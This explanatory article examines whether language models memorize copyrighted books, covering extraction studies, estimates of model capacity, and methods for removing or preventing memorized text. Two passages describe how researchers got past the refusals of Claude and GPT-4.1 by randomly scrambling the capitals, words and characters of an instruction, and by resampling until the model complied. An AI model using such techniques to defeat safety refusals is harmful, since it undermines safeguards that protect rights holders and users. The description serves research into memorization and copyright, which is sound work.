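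On 29 November, the team noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's chat interface. Companies routinely retire older models, and the paper does not attribute the removal to the disclosure. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The paper appeared the following month.

Cooper was a full-time Microsoft employee throughout the experiments and until December 2025. Microsoft is a defendant alongside OpenAI in the *New York Times* lawsuit. The paper discloses the job and says readers should not attribute its results or analysis to the company.

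In a separate study, Liu and colleagues have since reported recovering more text from some books than the January study got from Gemini or Grok. They found that, after further training, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of copyrighted books that were not part of that training. Those three models date from 2024 and 2025, and all four in the January study date from 2025, so neither set of figures can be assumed to apply to models released in 2026.

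## Does reproducing a passage show that it is in the weights?

The January 2026 study inferred from the production models' output that the weights encode parts of the books. Its main reason is the length of the matches.

Suppose a model has never seen a passage but knows English so well that it has an even chance of guessing each next word. Its chance of guessing 100 words in a row is

$$0.5^{100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31}$$

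or about once in $10^{30}$ tries. The study counted only near-verbatim passages with at least 100 matching words, and some ran to thousands.

The result depends heavily on the assumed even chance per word. With a 95 per cent chance per word, a model would get 100 words right about once in 170 tries. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how predictable unseen prose is for Llama 3.1 70B, using four books published after its training. They computed the probability of each 50-token passage, given the 50 tokens before it. Once they had removed quotations from older works, no passage had a probability above about $10^{-21}$. That works out at 38 per cent per token for the most predictable passage, so an even chance per word is a high estimate.

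### Could the text have come from the prompt or the web?

A chatbot will repeat almost any text that a user pastes in, so reproducing a passage that was in the prompt doesn't show that the passage is in the weights. Cooper and colleagues asked a chatbot version of OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, to repeat 3,000 passages from that data and 3,000 that were not in the data. It repeated both sets equally well.

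Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) make a broader objection in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*. As Lemley and Cooper summarize it, extraction depends too much on prompts and prior knowledge to be evidence that the model encodes the text. Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to using a brain scan to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at. The scan may carry information about the picture, but producing a recognizable image takes a further step. Lemley and Cooper reply that a separate system produces that image, whereas in extraction the model under study generates the text itself. The reply is convincing for the January study, because after the first sentence or two the researchers sent only requests to continue.

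The researchers also used the real text to get past the refusals of Claude and GPT-4.1. They randomly changed capitals, shuffled words and swapped letters for similar-looking symbols in their instruction until a reply matched the next words of the book. GPT-4.1 needed 5,179 attempts for the first Harry Potter book. Keeping the best of many attempts makes a lucky match more likely, but even 10,000 attempts, the limit, can account for only about 13 correct guesses between two equally likely options, because $2^{13}$ is about 8,000. They also didn't claim extraction from this first stage.

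A system can also reproduce a passage by searching the web and copying what it finds. That cannot explain the Llama result, because the researchers ran the model themselves, without web search. Copying is harder to rule out for the four production models, but their results don't look like it. Gemini and Grok reproduced most of the first Harry Potter book, which is in copyright, but hardly any of *Frankenstein*, which is free on many websites. Many runs also began accurately and then drifted into invented text, which would be strange if the system was copying from a page.

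### Could the model have predicted it?

The control novel in the January study, Gareth Brown's *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, was published digitally on 31 July 2025. None of the four models had training data from later than January 2025. None continued the novel's opening closely enough to pass the first stage, even though the researchers allowed up to 10,000 scrambled prompts for Claude and GPT-4.1. So trying many prompts was not enough by itself to produce a match.

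This control is modest, though, because it used one book and tested only the opening. The second stage never ran, so the test didn't measure how much of an unseen novel the models might have matched by luck or skill. *The Duchess War* failed in the same way even though it dates from 2012, so a failure at this stage doesn't show that a book is new to the model.

Cooper and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with the basic version of OLMo 2. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the model's training data ended and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, which it could not have seen. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether it continued the passage exactly.

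| Length of the continuation | Older passages reproduced | New passages reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | about 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | about 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the model completed new passages about a quarter as often as older passages from its training data. A test of only the older passages would therefore have counted a good deal of ordinary prediction as memorization. At 50 tokens this error almost disappears, and the one match among the new passages was text that the model had probably seen. The January study's minimum of 100 words is roughly 130 to 140 tokens.

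John Morris and colleagues, among others, have argued that extraction is unreliable evidence because models can also complete text that was not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues answer that these researchers overlooked training data that nearly duplicated the supposedly unseen text. Cooper and colleagues also point out that a weak test doesn't discredit one that properly compares seen and unseen passages.

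### Could it have learned the text from quotations?

A model may have learned a novel from web pages rather than from a file of the book, and extraction does not reliably show which. Llama's training data included Books3, whose copy of the first Harry Potter book is the British edition. But Lemley and Cooper report that Llama 3.1 70B generated the book with American spelling, so it probably learned the text mainly from another copy.

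This matters in a dispute about where a company got its books. It doesn't affect whether the text is in the weights, because a web page that reproduces a whole novel is also a copy of the novel.

Scattered quotations explain short passages better than long ones. One of the new books that Cooper and colleagues used for comparison, Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", and a model can reproduce those lines without having been trained on the novel. Models also often memorize the copyright notice of a book they have otherwise not memorized, because many books carry nearly the same notice. But the longest passage of Harry Potter that Gemini reproduced had 9,070 matching words. To explain that, quotations would have to cover practically every sentence, and the model would have to join them in the right order.

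### When extraction fails

The main runs had covered only first chapters because of GPT-4.1's refusals. The researchers suspected that it had memorized more, so they started again at every chapter. Each time, they supplied the chapter's first sentence, searched for a scrambled instruction that worked, and asked for the rest. They requested five replies at once and used the first that was not a refusal. If all five were refusals, they waited and sent the same request again. GPT-4.1 often complied after several refusals.

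According to *Extracting books from production language models*, this recovered more text than the main runs, but it took more effort and required supplying more of the book's text. The cost for the first Harry Potter book rose from $1.37 to about $22. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the earlier refusals had blocked text that the model had memorized.

Extraction can also fail because the model is too unlikely to generate a passage. Llama 3.1 70B's weights are public, so Cooper and colleagues could calculate the probability of every passage in *The Da Vinci Code* and compare the results with those for a newer book by the same author. About 68.5 per cent of the novel was in passages more probable than any in the newer book, but only 12.3 per cent was in passages that the model would almost certainly reproduce exactly within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of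 $10^{-21}$ would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

Cooper and colleagues count all of the 68.5 per cent as memorized, but reserve the term "extractable memorization" for passages that someone could realistically obtain from the model. If researchers can detect a passage only by checking the weights against a copy they already have, they have good evidence that the model was trained on it, but they have not shown that anyone could reconstruct it from the model.

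They also write that a failed test is not evidence against memorization, which seems too strong when the test is thorough. They scored every passage of *Killer Instinct*, another book in Llama's training data, found only one above the threshold, and describe this as effectively no memorization. A refusal from a production model is much weaker evidence against memorization.

### How far a success reaches

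A successful extraction is evidence only about the extracted text. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3,182 words from the first Harry Potter book, which shows that it had memorized those words. It may not have been trained on the whole book, because a first chapter can circulate separately as a free sample. The January team claimed that a complete book was in a model's training data only for the four books that Claude reproduced almost entirely.

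A result for one model also may not hold for related models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter book and *1984*, but Lemley and Cooper report that two earlier Meta models of similar size, Llama 1 65B and Llama 2 70B, had not memorized them to the same extent.

### Retelling a book in other words

Near-verbatim recall leaves out close paraphrase, which made up almost all of GPT-4.1's run on *A Game of Thrones*. About 4,000 of the run's 4,219 words were not counted as matches. In one generated passage, the young knight Ser Waymar faces the Others, inhuman creatures with swords like ice, while his companion Will looks on helplessly, as in George R.R. Martin's prologue. The researchers searched the novel for phrases from this passage and confirmed that the model had not copied it.

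The argument from length doesn't work for a paraphrase, because it depends on a single correct sequence of words and a fight in the snow can be retold in many ways. The model had certainly learned something about the scene, because the scene comes well after the opening lines that the researchers supplied. But it could have learned it from reviews, plot summaries or fan sites. To trace it to the novel, researchers would have to look for small details that those sources leave out and check how often the model gets such details right by chance. Without such a test, close paraphrase is evidence that a model has learned the story, but only weak evidence that its weights encode the author's text.

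### Does the model contain the book or instructions for making it?

It isn't obvious that a model "contains" a novel, even when it reproduces the novel almost exactly. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Meta and the image-generation company Stability AI in copyright cases, told The Atlantic in January 2026 that he was unsure, and suggested "a set of instructions that allows us to create a copy on the fly" as an alternative description. The choice of description may affect whether a court treats the model itself as an infringing copy.

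Lemley and Cooper took up the problem later that year by asking how much a user has to put in to get a text out. Microsoft Word can display *Hamlet*, but only if someone types the whole play, so nobody would say that *Hamlet* is in Word. Similarly, they point out that even if the digits of pi contain the play, coded as numbers, the number giving its position would normally be about as long as the play.

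Llama 3.1 70B would give the correct next 50 tokens of a novel it has never seen a probability of at most about 1 in $10^{21}$. Since $2^{70}$ is about $10^{21}$, a user would have to supply at least as much information as 70 answers to yes-or-no questions to steer the model to those tokens. According to Lemley and Cooper, the model gives the correct next 50 tokens a probability above 95 per cent throughout the first Harry Potter book, so the user has to supply almost no information. The information that the user doesn't supply has to come from the weights.

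An experiment can therefore show whether a model has stored information about a particular text or is merely good at writing, but not whether it has stored a copy or instructions that reliably produce the same text, because the output would be the same. An e-book is also data that a program follows to put words on a screen. Finding out which weights encode a passage would not help either. If they were spread all over the network, we would learn how the model stores the passage but not whether it holds a copy, since computers also scatter the pieces of ordinary files across a disk.

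Lemley and Cooper think the case for saying that a model doesn't contain a text is stronger when the text comes out only once in a thousand tries. They compare what the model holds in that case to a set of ingredients. If we said that the model contained the text, they argue, we might have to say that it also contained the other 999 outputs. But they acknowledge that the one output differs from the rest. In another thousand tries, the memorized passage would appear about once on average, while the other outputs would probably all be new, so repeating the test would distinguish memorized text from newly generated text.

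How often a model outputs a passage depends partly on how the program chooses tokens, so the frequency does not establish a cutoff below which the model no longer contains the passage. A passage that appears once in a thousand random draws may still be by far the most probable continuation, in which case beam search would produce it every time from the same weights. As Cooper and Grimmelmann point out, changing how a program draws tokens changes how much memorized text comes out without changing how much is in the model.

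## How much of its training text can a model hold?

Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce a whole novel, yet it is far too small to contain all the text it learned from. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text at about four characters per token. The model's 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up 140 gigabytes, less than a four-hundredth of the size of that text.

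This gap is a good reason to think that a model cannot store most of its training data. It is very weak evidence about whether a model has stored any particular book, because one book is a tiny part of that data. How easily a book would fit depends on how much information the weights can hold, which several teams have tried to measure.

### Bits per parameter

In *How much can language models memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question.

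A model's capacity to memorize is hard to measure with ordinary text, because the model may predict a sentence well either by having memorized it or by knowing English. Morris and colleagues call the information a model contains about a specific dataset "unintended memorization", and the information it contains about the process that produced the data "generalization". To measure capacity, they eliminated generalization by training models on random data. Random data have no grammar or facts, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them.

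Suppose that each token is a random choice from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one token takes 11 bits, because $2^{11}$ is 2,048. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, a single further bit is enough to specify it, so the other ten must be in the model. For a sequence of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, the calculation is

$$\text{bits memorized} = n\log_2 V + \sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2 P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

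The first term is the information in the sequence. The second is zero or negative, and subtracts whatever information the model still lacks.

The researchers add up the result for every sequence to get the total that the model has memorized. The model memorizes nearly all of a small dataset, so the total rises as they add data. Eventually it stops rising, and that maximum is the model's capacity. Capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

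The team trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that models memorize until they reach their capacity. With still more data, they begin to generalize, and they memorize less about the specific dataset.

### The sum for a 70-billion-parameter model

For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimate gives a capacity of

$$70\times10^{9}\times 3.6 = 2.52\times10^{11}\ \text{bits} \approx 31.5\ \text{gigabytes}$$

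Spread evenly over the training data, that is

$$\frac{2.52\times10^{11}\ \text{bits}}{15\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}} \approx 0.017\ \text{bits per token}$$

English prose contains roughly one bit of information per character beyond what a good predictor could guess. That is about four bits per token, or about 240 times the model's capacity per token of training data. Even if the weights held only memorized prose, they could store only about 63 billion tokens of unrepeated text, or 0.4 per cent of the training data.

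A novel of 500,000 characters, which is slightly longer than the first Harry Potter book, needs about 500,000 bits:

$$\frac{5\times10^{5}}{2.52\times10^{11}} \approx 2\times10^{-6}$$

So the novel takes up two millionths of the capacity, and the model could hold about half a million such novels if it held nothing else. Books3, the pirated collection in Llama's training data, has nearly 200,000 books, so a shortage of space cannot explain why the model memorized *1984* but hardly any of *Sandman Slim*.

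The 3.6-bit figure is the least certain part of the calculation. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimated that models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and their estimate did not change when they reduced the precision of each weight to 8 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random data with a different family of models and got only about 0.8 bits. The next table repeats the calculation for all three estimates.

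| Bits per parameter | Capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model | Bits per training token | Share of capacity for one novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 31.5 gigabytes | 0.017 | 2 millionths |
| 2 | 17.5 gigabytes | 0.009 | 4 millionths |
| 0.8 | 7 gigabytes | 0.004 | 9 millionths |

Extrapolating from small models adds to the uncertainty. Llama 3.1 70B is nearly 50 times as large as the largest model Morris and colleagues trained. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work by Lu and colleagues in which models' capacity for facts grew in proportion to their size. That result makes the extrapolation more plausible but doesn't confirm it at this scale.

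A model may also need many repetitions of its training text to reach full capacity. Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a public database. A commercial model may be trained on most of its text only a few times, so 31.5 gigabytes is better understood as an upper limit on what Llama 3.1 70B has memorized than as the amount itself.

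These doubts matter little for a single book, because a novel would still fit in the model unless the capacity estimate were about 500,000 times too high.

### Measuring one book at a time

Capacity limits how much text a model can memorize in total but doesn't show which texts it has memorized. To find out which, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3. They chose 100 of the books at random. The other 100 included popular and obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

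The usual test gives a model a 50-token prompt, always picks the most probable next token, and checks whether the continuation matches the original text exactly. This is quick, but it gives only a yes-or-no result and can miss text that the model often produces. For example, an early Llama model failed the test on one passage of *The Great Gatsby* because its most probable continuation differed slightly from the novel. With ordinary random sampling, the same model would output the exact text about once in seven tries.

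Cooper and colleagues instead used probabilistic extraction, which Jamie Hayes and colleagues had developed. It uses the product formula for a passage to calculate the chance that the model would output the 50 correct tokens exactly. The calculation assumes that the program draws each token at random from the 40 most probable. If any correct token is not among those 40, the passage gets a probability of zero.

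A passage counted as extracted if the model's probability of producing it was at least 0.1 per cent, or one in a thousand tries. This requires an average probability of about 87 per cent for each of the passage's 50 tokens. The correct token must also be the model's first choice for at least 41 of the 50. A token that is not the first choice has a probability of at most one half, so ten such tokens would limit the passage's probability to $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.098 per cent, which is below the threshold.

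The researchers took a window of 100 tokens from the beginning of a book, used the first 50 as the prompt and calculated the probability of the other 50. They then moved the window forward by ten characters and repeated the calculation, continuing to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so it needed about 27,000 windows. They made the windows overlap so much because they didn't know how the developers had divided the books during training, and the starting point of a passage can affect its probability.

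The result for a book is its coverage, which is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted passage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{characters in at least one extracted 50-token passage}}{\text{characters in the whole book}}$$

The control was Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the procedure flagged only four small areas. These contained famous quotations, including a passage from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had very probably learned from other sources.

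The 0.1 per cent threshold is also far stricter than the one Cooper and colleagues later used for *The Da Vinci Code*. The later threshold counts even passages too improbable to extract in practice. By that measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

### Why an average says little about a particular book

Before looking at individual books, Cooper and colleagues measured average rates in the usual way. They sampled 40,000 passages from 4,000 books in Books3, and did this three times. Among the models they tested, rates ranged from under 0.2 per cent for Phi 4 to about 0.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B.

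An average of 0.6 per cent could mean a few sentences from every book, or six complete books in every 1,000 and nothing from the rest. The actual distribution is very uneven, as the figures for two novels show. The columns give the share of each book made up of passages that a model would reproduce exactly with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
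|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

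All three models had both novels in their training data. At the usual threshold of 0.1 per cent, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of the Harry Potter book rises to about 96.3 per cent. Some of the remainder comes from the first chapter of the sequel, which is also in the Books3 file. Similarly, the file of *1984* includes a foreword that the model had not memorized.

A low average can also represent a large amount of text. If the books in Books3 average 500,000 characters, 0.6 per cent of the collection is about 1,200 novels' worth of text. By the earlier estimate, that would take up only about a quarter of one per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's capacity.

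### Differences between books and models

Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B, but many had more than 10 per cent. Cooper and colleagues extracted almost none of David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* or Graham Greene's *The Third Man* from any model they used. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized several other books almost completely, including *The Hobbit*. Coverage was also high for some books in the half that the researchers chose at random rather than for popularity, such as *The Alchemist* at 49.1 per cent.

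Two other models of about the same size, DeepSeek v1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had memorized far less of *The Alchemist*, with coverage of 3.9 and 5.8 per cent respectively. Larger models generally memorized more than smaller ones, and newer Llama models more than older ones of similar size, but these patterns did not hold for every book. At the 50 per cent level, Pythia 12B had memorized slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

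Coverage also depends on how much of the book is in the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts, so the shorter prompts had missed most of the memorized text. However, for a novel published after Llama 3.1's training, coverage stayed at zero at every prompt length, apart from the copyright notice.

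Requiring an exact match causes a further undercount. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) allowed up to five token changes in each 50-token passage. They found that 0.61 per cent of Wikipedia passages were extractable from OLMo 2 32B under the usual exact test, 1.42 per cent under probabilistic extraction, and at least 2.57 per cent when small differences were also allowed. The rate stayed near zero for Wikipedia text from after the model's training.

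The undercount was worse for larger models. For *The Great Gatsby*, allowing small differences added 76 extractable passages in Llama 2 7B and 1,606 in Llama 2 70B. With the 40-token limit, the larger model could not have produced most of its added passages exactly. The differences were often trivial. In one case, the model was likely to put a space after the dash in "money—that".

### From 50-token pieces to a whole book

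High coverage does not mean that a model can recite a book. Each window starts with 50 tokens of the real text, so anyone using this method to obtain a novel would already need about half of it. The run that started from "Mr. and Mrs. D" tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could produce the first Harry Potter book without being given these passages.

The coverage results suggested that it could. Probabilities were very high throughout the book, and they approached or reached 100 per cent when the researchers used longer prompts. In the run, the model's own output served as the longer prompt, so each correct passage made the next one more probable. As the model produced new text, the script discarded the oldest text, including the opening words the researchers had typed.

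Beam search also helped, because with random sampling a single unlucky token could have led the output away from the book's text. The researchers needed about 100 lines of ordinary code and a handful of attempts to find settings that worked. With those settings the procedure is deterministic, so it produces the same book every time.

Most of the remaining differences were in formatting, such as spaces, capital letters and the symbols that mark italics. The model very occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

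### Why a model memorizes some texts and not others

It is hard to tell from a finished model why it memorized a particular sentence. The sentence may have occurred often in the training data, or it may be simple and easy to predict. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, therefore trained their own models and controlled how often certain texts occurred.

The researchers started with a large collection of web text and removed documents that matched their test passages. They then inserted each passage at random places 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, choosing the number at random. The test material included extracts from books, Wikipedia articles and short biographies. They trained the main models, which had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Even with repetitions, the test material made up only 0.08 per cent of the smaller training set.

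Models memorized a passage better the more often it appeared in their training text. The same number of copies had less effect in the model trained on 500 billion tokens, where they made up a smaller share of the text, than in the one trained on 100 billion. The researchers could detect memorization after fewer copies in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one.

It makes sense that models memorize repeated text more readily, because a memorized passage takes up about the same space in the weights however often it occurs, but improves the model's predictions every time. Memorizing a novel that appears 1,000 times in the training data therefore brings 1,000 times the benefit of using the same space for a novel that appears once.

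Timing also had a strong effect on memorization. Wei and colleagues trained six more models in which the test passages appeared only during part of the training. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter, the model memorized them but lost them during later training on other text. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread throughout training. A famous text with copies all over the web is more likely to stay memorized, because the model is likely to encounter it again before forgetting it.

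A book's fame by itself seems to matter much less. Wei and colleagues compared popular and unpopular titles from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, while controlling how many copies they inserted into the training data. They expected models to memorize passages from the popular books better, because other web pages discuss those books more. The smaller model showed no noticeable difference, and the larger one memorized the popular books only slightly better. If this also holds for larger models, Llama 3.1 70B memorized *Harry Potter* mainly because its training data contained so many copies of the book's words, not because so many people write about the story.

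The open-weight results fit this explanation. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested, from several companies, had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations that appear on many websites.

A model can learn facts well from text that repeats them in different words, but it has to encounter an author's wording to memorize it. When Wei and colleagues replaced exact copies of invented biographies with paraphrases, the models could still supply many of the personal details. Given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on many paraphrases recalled the details more accurately than the one trained on the same number of exact copies.

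The number of copies a model must see before it memorizes a passage depends partly on how memorization is tested. After training on four copies of Wikipedia passages, one of the Hubble models gave them a measurably higher probability than passages it had not seen. A test of whether it could output the passages exactly showed no difference until the model had seen 16 copies.

These numbers don't transfer directly to a model like Llama 3.1 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters as the largest Hubble model and trained on 30 times as many tokens. The Hubble experiments also used short passages instead of complete novels. Their results suggest that Llama 3 models should have memorized less of the books than Llama 1 models, because they trained on far more text and each book was a smaller share of it, but they memorized more. The newer training data may have contained more copies of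 the books, or Meta may have changed something else that outweighed the effect of the extra text. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Meta has not released the data.

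## Can a model learn without memorizing?

The companies distinguish between learning patterns and keeping copies, and they assume that a model can do one without the other. The Hubble experiments give this assumption some support, since a model got better at predicting repeated passages before it could recite them.

The assumption could still fail in two ways. Good prediction might require some memorization, so nobody could train a capable model without it. Or the weights that encode a passage might also support the model's general abilities, so removing the passage from a finished model would damage the model.

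### The argument from rare examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman, then at Google, gave an influential argument for the first possibility. He wanted to explain why image classifiers often fit their training data almost perfectly, mislabelled pictures included, and still judged new pictures well. Standard theory held that such a close fit should make them worse at judging new pictures.

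Feldman's explanation is that a few kinds of example are common and many are rare. Most photographs of birds show familiar species from familiar angles, but a collection of $n$ photographs will also contain many that are the only one of their kind. Some of these belong to kinds that make up about one in $n$ of all photographs. More photographs of those kinds will turn up, so it is useful to remember that this one showed a bird. Others are oddities that will never recur. A learner cannot tell the two apart from a single example, so it has to memorize the oddities too in order to get the useful cases right.

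Feldman measures the memorization of an example by how much the classifier depends on having seen it:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{right label for } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{right label for } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

If a classifier labels a photograph correctly 95 per cent of the time when trained on it and 20 per cent of the time when not, the memorization score is the difference, 0.75. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5.

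The theorem gives a minimum for the extra errors a learner makes if it does not fit the one-off examples. In Feldman's illustration, there are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds of example, whose frequencies fall off as word frequencies do. About 17 per cent of the training examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which would be about 15 per cent with ten categories. Some practical evidence also supported the link between fitting such examples and accuracy. Training methods that strictly limit the influence of any single example had reached 82.7 per cent accuracy on photographs of house numbers, against 92.8 per cent for ordinary training.

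None of this shows that a language model has to store novels. Feldman's classifier must memorize a photograph's label, such as "bird", but need not be able to reproduce the photograph. One can treat a language model as a classifier whose label is the next token, but then the argument supports memorizing only what will help with similar cases later. An unusual name or technical term that appears once in the training data may well appear again in new text, whereas the exact wording of page 200 of a novel helps only with text that quotes that page. People often quote famous books on the web, so memorizing such a book does improve a model's predictions, but a model that hadn't memorized it would presumably lose little except the ability to quote it.

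Even for classifiers, it is unclear how far Feldman's theorem and later proofs apply to more typical datasets, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025). *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can combine memorized rare examples to handle new cases. That would make rare examples more valuable, but it would not be a reason to store a whole book.

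### What a model loses along with recitation

The second possibility is that memorized text and general ability share the same weights. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work, tested this by deleting part of a model's weights and checking which abilities disappeared. They used loss curvature to choose which part to delete, as described in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025).

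The loss is the prediction error that training reduces, and curvature measures how sharply it responds to a small change in the weights in a given direction. For a single memorized passage, curvature is very high in some directions, because a small change in them stops the model from reciting the passage. But these directions differ from passage to passage, so their curvature is close to zero when averaged over many texts. Directions that matter for many different texts still have fairly high curvature in the average. The researchers therefore expected memorized passages to depend on directions with low average curvature.

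Researchers estimated the average curvature of OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens of text. They then split some of the weights in three of its 32 layers into components and deleted the flattest ones. Before the edit, the model could reproduce the next 48 tokens exactly for nearly all of the test passages. Afterwards, it could do so for 3.4 per cent. The researchers also tested it on a set of historical quotations that they had not used in choosing their settings. The share of quotations for which the model could produce the last eight tokens fell from nearly all to 16.1 per cent.

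The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is hesitating between, rose from 19.04 to 22.84. The effect on other tasks varied a great deal:

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
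| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 sheep and got 220 instead of 260. Its recall of facts declined most for rarer ones. It could still name the largest cities of most countries it had answered correctly before, but its score for naming the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent.

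At least in this model, recitation can be separated from reasoning to a surprising degree, but much less from factual knowledge. This complicates the companies' claim that models take facts and not expression, because the edit could not remove recitation without damaging factual knowledge, though a more precise edit might. Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about why arithmetic suffered. The model may have memorized the sums, or exact calculation may need weights that few other tasks use.

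### Where the passages sit

A precise edit would require knowing which weights encode a passage. Researchers usually cannot tell, as Lemley and Cooper point out, but recent studies have made some progress with small models.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed 64 memorized passages, and 64 others for comparison, through the training of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Memorizing the passages involved the whole network, but especially its lower layers. Less than a tenth of the way through training, a model with one billion parameters already predicted more than 80 per cent of the tokens in the memorized passages correctly. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time, so the model was memorizing passages while it was still learning English.

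The researchers then set at most 0.002 per cent of that model's weights to zero. The model could no longer recite the passages, and its predictions for the comparison passages became only slightly worse. This looks like a much cleaner separation than Merullo and colleagues achieved, but the sample was small, and Eichin and colleagues say the effects on other predictions remain unclear.

The two studies also point to different locations. Merullo and colleagues got their results by editing layers 23 to 25 of 32, while Eichin and colleagues found memorization concentrated near the bottom of the network. The difference may be due to the models, which were not the same. It is also possible that neither edit erased the text, since changing any weight that a model needs for recitation could stop the recitation even if the text is still stored.

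Ordinary passages also seem harder to remove than unusual ones. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on children's stories and repeated 100 of the stories 128 times. For comparison, they trained other models on stories with strings of random tokens attached. Existing methods could remove the random strings with little damage to the model, but removing the natural stories did more damage or was less complete. They argue that a model encodes a story partly with the mechanisms it uses for all other stories, and they proved that ordinary training of a simplified network does not keep memorization separate from these general mechanisms. A novel is much more like the stories than the random strings, so success in removing random strings is weak evidence that a novel could be removed.

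The words of a single memorized passage differ in how much they depend on memorization. If a model has memorized "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", it needs only a knowledge of English to predict "is" but must have seen the number to predict the digits. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) measured this in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* by comparing a model's predictions with those of a second model that had seen less of the text in question. Across twelve combinations of models and datasets, the 10 per cent of tokens with the largest differences accounted for 30 to 89 per cent of the first model's total advantage. A large difference can also come from legitimate learning, so the method can't identify which individual tokens were copied. But the results suggest that a model uses a good deal of general knowledge of the language to recite a passage, which would help explain why memorized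 passages are hard to remove.

### Training models to memorize less

Developers can avoid that problem by preventing memorization, usually through deduplication, which means removing repeated text from the training data. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that removing exact repeats cut verbatim memorization to about a tenth, according to *Merlin* (2026), a paper about removing duplicates from prompts. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which retraining models on deduplicated text made attacks on private data much less successful, which confirms that repetition was a cause.

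Deduplication usually doesn't make a model less capable. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) summarizes studies in which models trained on deduplicated text did as well as or better than models trained on the original text, presumably because they spent less of their training on text they had already seen. There are exceptions, such as when Ghosal and colleagues trained a model to write children's stories. They had only a few stories to train it on, and repeating them helped.

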